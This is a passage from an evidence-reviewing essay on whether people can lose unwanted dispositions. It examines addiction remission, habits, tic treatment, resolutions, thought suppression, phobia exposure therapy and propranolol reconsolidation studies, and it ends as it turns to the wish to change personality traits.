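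Heyman thinks that people give up drugs for much the same reasons that they make other big decisions. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) lists money, fear of the law and the respect of one's family among the factors associated with quitting, and reports that former addicts often say they wanted to be better parents. On this view, rejecting one's addiction helps to end it, but often only after years of dependence. Quitting is also associated with factors that are not reasons, such as having no other psychiatric problems, so the decision to quit is at most part of the explanation.

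John Kelly, a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, led a survey of 2,002 Americans who said that they used to have a problem with alcohol or drugs but no longer did. Almost half had resolved it without assistance. The median number of serious attempts they remembered making was two. The average was higher, at 5.35, because a few people reported very many attempts, up to 100. About 13% said they had made no serious attempt.

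White and Kelly (2019), in *Recovery Attempts*, recommend that researchers publish both the average and the median, and warn against treating mild and severe problems as a single condition. Even the median is a poor guide to the chances of someone trying to stop now because, like the lowest of the Ontario estimates, it leaves out everyone who has not succeeded. Day, Manitsa and colleagues (2024), in *The UK National Recovery Survey*, found that 5% of 2,061 British adults said they had overcome such a problem, but to calculate a success rate we would need to know how many had tried.

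### Heroin users returning from Vietnam

Settling whether implicit bias comes from people or from their surroundings would require a study of people who moved. Such a study exists for heroin. In 1971 the American government feared that soldiers would bring heroin addiction home from Vietnam, so it commissioned the sociologist Lee Robins to investigate. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) describes the results. Robins's team chose a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive for opiates before leaving Vietnam. The team interviewed 95% of the men 8 to 12 months after their return and obtained urine samples from nearly all of them.

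In the random sample, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam and about 20% had shown symptoms of dependence. After coming home, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again in the first year. That 1% is a share of all the men, including those who never used heroin. If everyone who became addicted again came from the 20%, about one in twenty of the dependent men relapsed. Heyman likewise reports that 95% of the dependent men were in remission after one year, 88% after three years and 96% after 24 years.

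Far fewer of the men gave up the drug entirely. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis*, a review of follow-up studies, reports on 281 men who had considered themselves addicted in Vietnam. Only 39% said they had used no narcotics in the three years after their return, though few of the 281 became dependent again.

Hall and Weier attribute the recovery largely to the change in surroundings. In Vietnam, heroin was about 90% pure and a habit cost $6 a day, so most users could smoke it. In the United States, it was less than 10% pure and cost $20 a bag, and injecting was the only efficient way to use it. The returning men could still get it easily, but they feared addiction, illness, arrest and the disapproval of friends and family. Most had also used heroin less than daily and for under a year, so their habits were less established than a typical American heroin addict's.

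Some of the men may have replaced heroin with alcohol. About one in four veterans had drunk heavily before the war, and one in six did so in Vietnam, where alcohol was harder to get. Three years after coming home, over a third of the men had serious drinking problems, and those who had used heroin in Vietnam were especially likely to have them. Heyman argues that people don't generally swap one drug for another, because dependence on illegal drugs as a whole falls with age, but that doesn't rule out a switch to alcohol.

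### Why clinics see the hardest cases

Heyman reports that 6% of the men who were dependent when they left Vietnam received treatment. Nearly 70% of the treated men relapsed within a year, compared with fewer than 12% of the untreated men. Treatment is unlikely to have caused the difference, since the men in the most trouble were the most likely to seek it.

Until the mid-1970s, nearly all research on addiction studied people who had been in treatment, often in American prison hospitals. Many were men with long arrest records and little education or work, and Heyman points out that people with these characteristics tend not to quit. The results were discouraging. *The data for the maturing out hypothesis* cites a study in which 19% of 108 former patients in Puerto Rico had been abstinent for at least three years, and another in which 40% of 100 patients had reached three years of abstinence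 two decades after hospital treatment. The NIAAA, the US government's alcohol research institute, notes that clinical samples include more severe cases and exclude people who recovered without treatment.

Clinics also see more of the long-lasting cases because people who stay addicted for longer have more opportunities to turn up. Suppose 100 people become addicted every year, and 90 of them recover after two years while the other ten take 30 years. At any time there will be 180 addicts who recover within two years and 300 who take 30. If a doctor treats a random selection of current addicts, more than 60% of them will have the long-lasting kind of addiction, although only 10% of the people who become addicted do.

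Clinic patients sometimes do better, however. One study compared 371 alcohol-dependent adults who had entered treatment programmes with 111 from the general population. A year later, 57% of the patients had not drunk in the previous 30 days, against 12% of the others. The patients had probably recently decided to stop, whereas many of the others may not have been trying. The treatment may also have helped.

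### Whether the surveys count mild cases

Critics of the high remission rates say that many of the people who recovered were never badly addicted, and some said this of the Vietnam veterans. The NIAAA accepts the general point that a sample with milder problems will show more recovery. Heyman replies that if recovering proves someone was never an addict, no evidence could show that addicts recover. This is a good reply to critics who define addiction as permanent, but the mildest cases may still account for much of the remission.

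The definition of remission makes this more likely. A person with three of the seven symptoms is dependent, and if one symptom disappears they are in remission. A survey from the early 1980s required people to have no symptoms, and found that 57% of those who had ever had a drug problem were in remission. Three later surveys allowed up to two symptoms and found 76% to 83%. The earlier survey also included people who had abused drugs without being dependent, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole difference.

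Alcohol shows more clearly how much depends on the definition. Dawson, Grant and colleagues (2006), in *Recovery From DSM–IV Alcohol Dependence*, studied 4,422 Americans who had been dependent on alcohol before the past year. *Advances in Alcoholism Treatment* gives their status at the time of the survey:

- 25.0% were still dependent.
- 27.3% were in partial remission, with some symptoms left.
- 11.8% had no symptoms but drank at levels that put them at high risk of relapse.
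- 17.7% drank at low-risk levels.
- 18.2% did not drink at all.

So 75% were no longer dependent, but only 36% were abstaining or drinking at low-risk levels. People who recover from dependence on one drug can also still have other problems. *Is Recovery from Cannabis Dependence Possible* found in a Canadian survey that 72% of people who had once been dependent on cannabis were in remission, but only 53% were free of mental illness, suicidal thoughts and addictions. Among people who had never been dependent on cannabis, the figure was 92%.

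Surveys also miss some addicts, such as those in prison. Heyman calculated how this could affect the remission rate, using one research group's estimate that including prisoners would add about 25% to the number of addicts. If none of the added addicts had quit, the rate would fall from 80% to 64% (80 out of 125), and if half had quit, it would be 74%. For the rate to fall to 20%, surveys would have to miss three addicts for every one they counted, and none of those missed could have quit. Surveys probably haven't missed that many people, so this objection weakens the main finding less than the objection about mild cases does.

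### Whether the craving goes

The diagnostic manual behind these figures did not include craving among its seven signs of dependence. Someone who longs for cocaine every day but never takes it could therefore count as fully recovered, although they have only suppressed the disposition. A former smoker likewise counts as having quit whether or not they still want cigarettes.

Late relapses suggest that the disposition often persists after people quit. By one estimate, about 37% of smokers who go a year without a cigarette later start again. Withdrawal can hardly be the cause, since nicotine leaves the body within days. Many of these people probably still have a learned tendency to want a cigarette when stressed or among smokers, though others may have decided that they would rather smoke. The veterans' reasons for avoiding heroin also seem to show that they were resisting a desire for it,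 because a man with no such desire has little need to worry about being arrested for using it. Psilocybin, appetite drugs and brain lesions may act on the craving more directly.

The best evidence for removal comes from the 17.7% of formerly dependent drinkers who now drink at low-risk levels. They regularly face the most obvious trigger for their old behaviour, alcohol itself, without returning to it. Some may have lost the disposition to drink compulsively, while others may be deliberately limiting how much they drink or may have had only mild problems to begin with. It is harder to tell whether the 18.2% who abstain have lost the disposition, because their abstinence doesn't show whether a drink would bring the old pattern back.

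## Unwanted habits and tics

People can keep doing something out of habit long after they have stopped wanting to. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) defines habits as "response dispositions" that cues activate automatically because those cues were present when the person did the same thing before. A cue can be a place, a person, or the action that usually comes just before (Wood and Neal, 2007, *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals*).

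A habit starts as something a person does for a reason, such as eating popcorn at the cinema because it tastes good. Each repetition strengthens the link in memory between the cinema and eating, until being in the cinema is enough to start the eating. The link doesn't include the reason, so it can survive after the reason has gone. Similarly, a rat that has pressed a lever for food many times will keep pressing it after eating its fill, or after researchers have paired the food with a toxin.

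### Stale popcorn

Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested this idea on people in *The Pull of the Past*. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. Some boxes held hour-old popcorn, and others held week-old popcorn. Another 60 people got the same kinds of popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

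People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. But in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, while people with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of the stale popcorn. In the meeting room, even people with strong habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

In a second experiment, 89 people in a cinema ate popcorn from a box with a handle, which made them hold the box in one hand and eat with the other. Those with strong habits ate no less stale popcorn than fresh when they used their usual hand. When they used the other hand, they ate about 13 percentage points less of the stale popcorn than the fresh, though this difference could be due to chance.

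The evidence is not very strong. In the first experiment, people with strong habits ate about 10 percentage points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh in the cinema, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the conditions made no difference to how habits worked, results at least as strong as the main ones would still occur about 4% of the time in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

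Habitual eaters may also have had a reason to eat stale popcorn. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that a film may not feel complete to them without popcorn, and *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* adds that people may enjoy the smell, the sound of chewing or having something to do. The second experiment counts against this, since someone who wants the full cinema experience should want popcorn whichever hand they eat with, although eating clumsily might spoil the experience. Such habits have also proved hard to produce in the laboratory, where *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts.

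The cinemagoers disliked the popcorn, but they may not have objected to their habit of eating it. Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016) describe a closer match to an unendorsed disposition, the "habit slip", in which someone intends to use a new product but falls back into using the old one.

### Changing the surroundings

If cues drive habits, habits should be easier to change away from those cues. Neal and colleagues cite studies of people who moved house. While people stayed in the same place, their habits continued with little influence from their goals. After they moved somewhere without the old cues, they acted on their goals more. Leaving the old cues may also have helped the Vietnam veterans who gave up heroin after returning home.

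But being in the meeting room had not removed people's strong popcorn habits, and they would probably have eaten stale popcorn at their next film. Avoiding the cues therefore manages a habit rather than removing it, unless the habit also fades from disuse. Avoidance also isn't always practical. Dieters can't easily avoid every place where they overeat, so Neal and colleagues suggest that they try eating with their non-dominant hand.

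### What remains after leaving a religion

Feelings and attitudes can also outlast the beliefs that once justified them. The psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared religious, formerly religious and never-religious people in the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. *Religious residue* (2021) reports that people who have left a religion keep some of its psychology and behaviour. For example, they were more likely to continue volunteering than to stop.

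Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, notes that many non-religious people volunteer too. Volunteering may be part of how people see themselves, whether or not they are religious. Some people who leave a religion keep its beliefs. The John Templeton Foundation gives the example of Americans who stopped identifying as evangelicals after the 2016 election but may still have believed in God.

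Former believers may be glad that they still volunteer, but they are less likely to welcome the lingering negative beliefs that *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) later examined. These studies suggest that a disposition can persist after its justification is gone. They did not follow people who were trying to remove a disposition, so they don't show how often people succeed.

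### Habit reversal training

Tics are sudden movements or sounds that a person makes repeatedly, often after an uncomfortable urge. People with Tourette's disorder have had them for at least a year. In 1973 the psychologists Nathan Azrin and Gregory Nunn published a treatment for tics and nervous habits, which therapists also use for hair-pulling and nail-biting. The *European clinical guidelines for Tourette syndrome and other tic disorders* describe how it works for tics:

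1. The patient lists all current tics, rates how severe they are, and usually starts with the most bothersome one.
2. In awareness training, the patient learns to notice the tic as it happens, and then to notice the urge or other signals that come before it.
3. The patient chooses a competing response, which is a movement that makes the tic physically impossible and that they can keep up for a while. It usually involves the same muscles.
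4. The patient practises this response with the therapist and then at home.
5. Once the response reliably prevents the tic, the patient moves on to the next one.

A child whose neck jerks might look down and tense the neck until the urge passes. Someone who bites their nails or pulls out their hair might clench their fists instead. Many therapists also ask a parent, partner or friend to give the patient reminders and praise.

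The best-known trial, *Behavior therapy for children with tourette disorder* (2010), randomly assigned 126 children aged 9 to 17 to either an expanded version of habit reversal training or supportive therapy and education. The children had eight sessions over ten weeks, and the assessors did not know which treatment each child had received. The Carlat Report's *Habit Reversal Training Effective Treatment for Tourette’s Syndrome* gives the results. Average tic severity, on a scale from 0 to 50, fell from 24.7 to 17.1 with habit reversal and from 24.6 to 21.1 with supportive therapy. The assessors rated 52.5% of the habit reversal group as much or very much improved, compared with 18.5% of the other group. Black (2017) expresses this as one extra child improving for every three treated.

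Six months later, 87% of the improved children whom the researchers could reach were still benefiting. If the improved children they couldn't reach did equally well, about 46% of all the children who received habit reversal benefited for at least six months.

Eleven years after the trial, researchers traced 80 of the 126 participants. According to the Tourette Association of America, 40% were in partial remission. But tics often lessen as children grow up, and they had become less severe across the whole sample. *Long-term outcomes of behavior therapy for youth with Tourette disorder* reports that even those who had responded well to treatment as children reached only partial remission. *Longitudinal and cross-sectional predictors of sleep disturbance in a treatment follow-up sample* reports only 27 such responders, 21 from the habit reversal group and six from the other.

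The results for adults are mixed. *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Behavior Therapy for Tics* cites several trials in which habit reversal helped adults more than supportive therapy, and a meta-analysis of eight trials in which older patients tended to benefit more than younger ones. But in a German trial with 161 adults, an online version lowered tic severity by only 2.5 points, compared with 1.3 for a placebo. *Digital and remote behavioral therapies for treating tic disorders* notes that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Face-to-face treatment did not do significantly better than the placebo either, though only 24 people received it. The online group kept improving after treatment ended, and the trial report, *ONLINE-TICS*, suggests they may have continued to practise.

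It is unclear whether habit reversal removes the disposition or suppresses it. The Carlat Report says that the competing response counters the urge and doesn't just suppress the tic. If the urge weakens with practice, the disposition is weakening too. But the severity scale rates the tics themselves, so a child who has fewer urges can get the same score as one who has become better at blocking tics. The average child still had a fair number of tics after treatment. These trials covered only tics, so hair-pulling and nail-biting may not respond equally well.

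### Self-monitoring and if-then plans

Because these trials tested the whole package, they don't show what awareness training would achieve without a competing response. Studies of self-monitoring offer some indirect evidence. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) cites one in which regular progress questionnaires did not help people lose weight, and another in which more frequent monitoring did not help smokers quit. Learning their scores on a test of implicit racial bias did not make students less biased either.

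A trial on snacking gives self-monitoring a better chance of having worked. Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2026), in *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength*, recruited 313 people who had a habit of eating unhealthy snacks at home and wanted to cut down. Each person identified a cue for their snacking, such as an afternoon coffee break. Most of them then made an if-then plan, which specifies what to do when the cue appears. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three types of plan:

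- doing something else, such as eating a healthy snack;
- resisting the snack, for example with motivating self-talk;
- making the snacks unavailable.

A control group of 50 made no plan, and the researchers asked them not to work on their habit. Each evening for 12 weeks, everyone rated the strength of their habit by how automatic the snacking felt, on a scale from 0 to 4.

In the first week, people with a plan improved about twice as fast as the control group (0.07 points a day against 0.03). By the end, the average score had fallen from about 2.6 to 1.5 with a plan and 1.7 without one, and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the first type of plan to work best, because it attaches a new response to the old cue, but they found no clear difference between the three types.

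The control group may have improved because daily self-monitoring weakens a habit, or because its members wanted to snack less and tried to do so despite the instructions. The researchers also accepted only people with fairly high scores, some of whom had probably scored unusually high that day and would have scored lower later anyway. A group that did no monitoring would have helped to show whether monitoring had an effect.

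The plans may also have had little chance to work. About a third did not match the type the researchers had assigned, and participants recorded an average of fewer than nine encounters with their cue. Other evidence on if-then plans is no more encouraging. Oscarsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 59 students planned when, where and how to keep their New Year's resolutions, reflected on their reasons, or did neither. A month later, the three groups had done about equally well. The plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face also had no clear lasting effect on implicit bias.

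### New Year's resolutions

New Year's resolutions are changes that people choose for themselves. In one study that Oscarsson and colleagues describe, 77% of 200 people were still keeping their resolutions after a week, 55% after a month, 40% after six months and 19% after two years. In another, 46% of people who had made a resolution were succeeding after six months, compared with 4% of people who wanted to make a similar change but planned to do it later. So deciding to start seems to matter, though people who make resolutions are probably also more ready to change.

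Oscarsson and colleagues followed 1,066 members of the Swedish public through 2017 to see whether they kept their New Year's resolutions. At the end of the year, 55% of those who replied said they were mostly keeping them. But 31% did not reply, and if all of them had failed, the success rate would be only 38%. Nobody checked the answers, and a vague resolution such as taking better care of oneself is easy to count as a success.

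People who resolved to do something succeeded more often (58.9%) than people who resolved to stop or avoid something (47.1%). This is discouraging for people who want to be rid of a disposition, though they could rephrase the goal, for instance by resolving to eat fruit in the afternoon instead of resolving not to eat biscuits. But the participants chose their own goals, and the goals they phrased positively may have been easier.

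The researchers also asked one randomly chosen group to phrase their goals positively, make them specific and set interim targets. This group did no better than a group that got no support, and worse than a group that got a little support. The researchers suggest that specific goals and deadlines make failures easier to notice, so the extra advice may have lowered people's ratings of their success without making them less successful.

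### Trying not to think about something

People who want to get rid of a thought often just try not to think it. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), asked 34 students to say whatever came into their heads. Half of them spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they did, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order.

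While trying not to think of the bear, students still thought of it more than once a minute. When they were free to think of it afterwards, they did so about 22 times, compared with 16 for students who had been free to think of it from the start. Wegner attributes this rebound effect to the way people look for other things to think about, such as a computer on the desk, which become linked to the bear and later remind them of it. In a second experiment, the rebound was smaller when students had one particular thought to use as a distraction.

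The evidence for the rebound is weak. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 31 studies and found an average rebound of only d = 0.19, which was no longer distinguishable from zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) notes that the effect went in the opposite direction in 46% of the 2020 paper's comparisons. The claim that suppressing a stereotype makes people more biased also deserves some doubt, because it describes the same kind of effect.

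Wang and colleagues found that suppressing a thought usually works while people are doing it, but backfires if they have to do something else demanding at the same time. Part of the apparent success comes from the comparison, though, because most control groups were trying to think about the thing the others were avoiding.

Another kind of experiment suggests that suppression can have a lasting benefit. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try not to think of the second. Later they remember those second words less well than words from pairs they did not see again. Niczyporuk considers this result more reliable than the rebound. But forgetting a recently learned word is presumably much easier than losing a craving or fear that has lasted for years. The effect is also only small to moderate in healthy people, and a meta-analysis found no significant effect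 in people with psychological disorders or symptoms, who often have the most trouble with unwanted thoughts.

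## Fears that people know to be groundless

Many people with a phobia know that what they fear can't hurt them. A man can sincerely tell his children that house spiders are harmless and still be unable to stay in a room with one. He is much like Truffle, whose correct beliefs about his students don't stop his biased reactions. But a phobia is easier to measure than an implicit bias, because a researcher can put a spider on a table and see how close the man gets to it.

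Doctors diagnose a specific phobia when a fear is out of proportion to the danger, causes immediate anxiety and avoidance, interferes with the person's life, and has lasted at least six months. Between 7.7% and 12.5% of adults have one at some point, according to *User Experience and Socioemotional Evaluation of Virtual Therapist Character Types*. Not all of them think their fear is groundless. In 2013, the American Psychiatric Association removed from its diagnostic manual the requirement that adults recognise their fear as excessive, partly because many people with phobias overestimate the danger.

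### Exposure therapy

The standard treatment is exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear and come to no harm. As *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes it, the patient and therapist first list feared situations from the least to the most frightening. The patient then works up the list, staying in each situation instead of escaping from it. For a fear of spiders, the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety, posttraumatic stress* give this example:

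1. Look at pictures of spiders.
2. Hold a rubber spider.
3. Look at a live spider in a jar.
4. Touch the jar.
5. Stand two feet from a live spider.
6. Touch a live spider.

Treating a phobia usually takes several weekly sessions, but in the 1980s the Swedish psychologist Lars-Göran Öst developed a version that takes one session of up to three hours. *One-session treatment of specific phobias* (2008) describes how the therapist demonstrates each step, encourages the patient, and turns the patient's predictions into experiments. A patient who is sure that a spider will run straight up their arm can test this by putting a hand near it. Wright, Tindall and colleagues gave children a version of the treatment in *One session treatment (OST) is equivalent to multi‐session cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT)* (2022). It began with an hour of planning, and the child stayed at each step until their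 anxiety had fallen by at least half.

### How many people it helps

*Psychological approaches in the treatment of specific phobias* (2008) combined 33 randomised trials. Exposure therapy did much better than no treatment, and better than placebo treatments and other kinds of psychotherapy. Real-life exposure worked better than imagined or virtual exposure, but only in the short term. *Innovative virtual reality exposure therapy for anxiety and posttraumatic stress disorder*, which covers 26 trials, reports that virtual exposure still has a large effect on phobia symptoms, at 0.98 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient had milder symptoms than about 84% of the comparison group.

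Some small trials of Öst's method had high success rates. In *One-session group treatment of spider phobia*, 42 patients had one three-hour session in a small or large group. Right afterwards, 82% of the patients in small groups and 70% of those in large groups showed clinically significant improvement. A year later the figures were 95% and 75%. In *One- vs. five-session treatment of dental phobia* (2008), 40 people had avoided the dentist for an average of 11.4 years before treatment, and 77% sought dental care in the year after it.

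Results in ordinary clinics can be much worse. Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 268 English children to either Öst's method or several sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which combines exposure with work on the child's thoughts. Most had severe phobias, commonly of vomiting, dogs or injections. The researchers set each child ten steps towards the thing they feared. Before treatment the typical child managed three. Six months later the average was just over seven in both groups, but 73% of the children in each group still had a phobia.

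Missed treatment explains only a little of this. By the six-month follow-up, 37% of the children had received only part of the treatment or none, in some cases because of the pandemic. But about two thirds of those who completed treatment also still had a phobia. The threshold for diagnosis was strict. The researchers generally used the child's account or the parent's, whichever was worse, so a child could go from terror to moderate fear, and from three steps to ten, and still have the diagnosis.

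Adults with other anxiety disorders also have mixed results. According to *Dopamine*, a review of how people learn from therapy, only about half of anxious patients improve by the end of exposure-based treatment.

Few good studies have followed people with specific phobias for more than six months, as *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia Using Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* notes. The longer follow-ups are fairly encouraging. In one trial covering several kinds of phobia, 68 of 80 patients reported on their symptoms after two years, and their improvement had lasted, though about half of them still felt they needed more treatment.

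### Why the fear can come back

The theory behind exposure comes from experiments on conditioning. A rat that hears a tone before every electric shock soon freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the rat freezes less and less, which psychologists call extinction.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model in which extinction is unlearning. In the simplest case, the link between tone and shock has a strength V, and each tone changes it by a(λ − V), where λ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't, and a is the speed of learning. If a is 0.3, each tone without a shock removes 30% of V, so ten of them reduce it from 1 to about 0.03. The fear should be almost gone, and only new pairings of the tone with a shock should bring it back.

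*The computational nature of memory modification* explains why psychologists have rejected this part of the model. Extinguished fear can return in three ways without any new pairing:

- Spontaneous recovery is the return of fear with time. In *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, researchers extinguished a fear in rats, tested them a day later, and found that the fear came back over the following weeks.
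- Renewal is the return of fear in a different place. A rat may learn to fear the tone in one box and lose the fear in another. It will tend to freeze again when it goes back to the first box, and *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* adds that this can happen even in a box that is new to it.
- Reinstatement is the return of fear after a fresh shock that comes without the tone. According to *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, it is stronger if the shock happens in the place where the researchers later test the animal.

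The psychologist Mark Bouton, who ran many of the experiments on renewal, concluded that extinction creates a second memory, that the tone is safe. This memory competes with the first one and depends more on the place where the animal learned it. The experiments don't rule out that extinction also weakens the first memory, but some of that memory must survive, because the fear can return without new pairings.

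If exposure works in the same way, someone who has learned to handle spiders in a clinic might panic at one in the bathroom years later. *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* cites studies in which 19% to 62% of successfully treated patients had some return of fear. But the return can be too slight to change how patients behave. *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure* reports on patients with specific phobias who could get as close to what they feared at follow-up as right after treatment, even in an unfamiliar place. At their closest approach, though, they felt more afraid than they had then.

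The Canadian guidelines recommend practising in several settings, which should make the new memory less dependent on any one of them. Patients who keep encountering spiders after treatment get further exposure, which may be why people in Öst-style groups were doing slightly better after a year.

### Trying to weaken the original memory

A treatment that weakened the first memory directly might prevent the fear from returning. Some researchers think reconsolidation makes this possible. On this theory, recalling a memory can make it unstable for a few hours, until the brain stores it again, probably by making new proteins. A drug that disrupts this step could weaken the memory. The drugs researchers first used for this in rats are too toxic for people, but propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, might work safely.

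In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) showed participants at the University of Amsterdam two pictures of spiders, one of which came with a mild shock. The next day, participants took either propranolol or a placebo and then saw that picture once without a shock. On the third day, the placebo group still startled more at a loud noise while looking at that picture. The propranolol group did not, and fresh shocks didn't bring the fear back, although they still knew which picture had come with the shock. Their fear had gone but their belief in the danger remained, which is roughly the reverse of a phobia.

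Soeter and Kindt then tried the method on people who were already afraid of spiders. *An abrupt transformation of phobic behavior after a post-retrieval amnesic agent* (2015) describes three groups of 15. One group faced a tarantula for two minutes and then took 40 mg of propranolol. Another faced the tarantula and took a placebo, and the third took propranolol without facing the tarantula.

People who had both faced the tarantula and taken propranolol could afterwards touch or even hold spiders, and the change lasted at least a year. The other two groups did not improve, although they faced spiders again at each test. The people who improved did not report less fear until the three-month follow-up. Psychiatric News (2015) quotes Soeter and Kindt's view that this challenges cognitive behavioural therapy, which generally assumes that people have to change what they think before they change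 what they do.

Later studies have not reproduced such a clear result. *Placebo and Non-specific Effects in Reconsolidation-Based Treatment for Arachnophobia* (Elsey and Kindt, 2021) began with 43 people who had a full spider phobia, which the 2015 study did not require. All of them took propranolol after one of four kinds of encounter with a tarantula, and about a week later between half and three quarters of each group could touch one. Elsey and Kindt then gave another 26 people either propranolol or a placebo, and found no evidence that propranolol worked better. The encounter itself, or the expectation of getting better, could explain the improvement. *Over the Edge* also reports lasting improvement after propranolol, but it had no placebo group, so it is weak evidence that the drug was responsible.

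*Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 69 people faced a tarantula and then took either propranolol or a placebo. Two days later, when most of them met spiders again, the propranolol group did not do clearly better, because the placebo group had also improved a lot. But over the following year, the propranolol group approached spiders more closely than the placebo group and came to report less fear. Another propranolol group did not meet spiders in the laboratory again until four weeks later, and it did no better than the placebo group.

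Peters and colleagues suggest that propranolol helps only if people soon discover that they can now face a spider. This may be right, but they had not predicted that the benefit would appear so late. Only 51 people came back for the final test with spiders. Propranolol also did not lower heart rate or blood pressure more than the placebo did, so it is unclear whether the drug had much effect on the body.

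The laboratory findings behind the treatment are also in doubt. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* describes a test at another university, KU Leuven, in which 60 people learned to fear a picture. Taking propranolol after a reminder did not weaken the fear. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not reproduce an earlier result from their own Amsterdam laboratory, though problems with the data made the failure hard to interpret. However, *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports that propranolol worked when people took it before a reminder shock.

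Supporters of reconsolidation can reply that a memory becomes unstable only after the right kind of reminder. But Peters and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet check whether a memory has become unstable in a living person, so supporters could give the same reply to any failed experiment.

Even a successful experiment might not mean that the memory is weaker. The Leuven researchers cite work in which rats learned to avoid a compartment where they had received a shock. The rats stopped avoiding it after they were given a reminder and then a drug that blocks protein production. When they were given the same drug before the test, they avoided the compartment again. The memory was apparently still there, but the rats could retrieve it only in the drugged state.

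### What knowing better contributes

Education about a fear reduces it less than exposure does. Wright and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a single exposure session helped young people more than education and support did, according to clinicians' ratings but not the young people's own questionnaires. Education and support may still help, since even placebo treatments worked better than no treatment in the 33 trials.

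Talking therapy seems to work better against other fears. *Efficacy of exposure versus cognitive therapy in anxiety disorders* found that cognitive therapy, which helps patients examine and test their beliefs, was about as good as exposure for panic disorder. It did better than exposure for social phobia, though only three small studies compared them. People with panic disorder often have false beliefs that a therapist can correct, such as that a racing heart means a heart attack. Someone who already knows that spiders are harmless may have no such belief to correct.

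Someone who knows that his fear is groundless may still be wrong about himself. Peters and colleagues give the example of a person who believes that they can't cope with spiders and have to run away. In their study, people reported much less fear after encountering spiders again, even if they had taken the placebo. Touching a tarantula is probably more convincing evidence that they can cope than a therapist's assurance.

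Rejecting a fear can also lead people to seek treatment, but fewer than 8% of those with specific phobias do. Some could manage without a therapist. In the trial with the two-year follow-up, patients who practised exposure by themselves did as well as those who practised with a clinician. But in another trial of 34 spider-phobic patients, one session with a therapist worked better than two weeks with a manual.

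Phobias are the most hopeful case so far, because people can greatly reduce them with a known procedure, often for a year or more. It is less clear that this removes the disposition. Someone who calmly carries spiders out of the house for ten years has lost the phobia for most practical purposes, but if one bad scare could bring it back, some of the old learning remained.

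## Personality traits people want to change

A phobia concerns one kind of thing, but many people would like to change something broader about themselves, such as being shy, disorganised or anxious. Personality psychologists describe these tendencies with five traits, known as the Big Five:

- extraversion (being sociable, assertive and energetic);
- agreeableness (being compassionate and considerate);
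- conscientiousness (being organised, hard-working and responsible);
- emotional stability (rarely feeling anxious, sad or angry), the opposite of neuroticism;
- openness to experience (being curious and drawn to art and new ideas).

Psychologists usually measure the traits by asking people about themselves. One common questionnaire has 60 statements such as "I am someone who is outgoing, sociable", with 12 for each trait. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score on a trait is the average of its 12 ratings.

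*You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers ask about each trait in turn, 85% to 95% of people say they would like more of it. When researchers ask only whether people would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds name something. The second figure is probably closer to the share who reject a trait they have, since almost anyone will agree that they could be a little more organised.

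Studies of people who want to change their personality are the most direct test of whether rejecting a disposition is enough to lose it, because researchers measure how much people want to change and then track the trait for months. But traits come in degrees, and no score marks the point at which someone has stopped being shy, so researchers report the average change in a trait rather than how many people succeeded.

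### Whether wanting to change predicts change

The psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley followed two groups of students for 16 weeks in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015). In both groups, students who wanted more of a trait tended to gain more of it than other students, by their own ratings. Jarrett (2015), in *You can change your personality at will*, gives the sample sizes as 135 and 151 and describes the changes as very modest.

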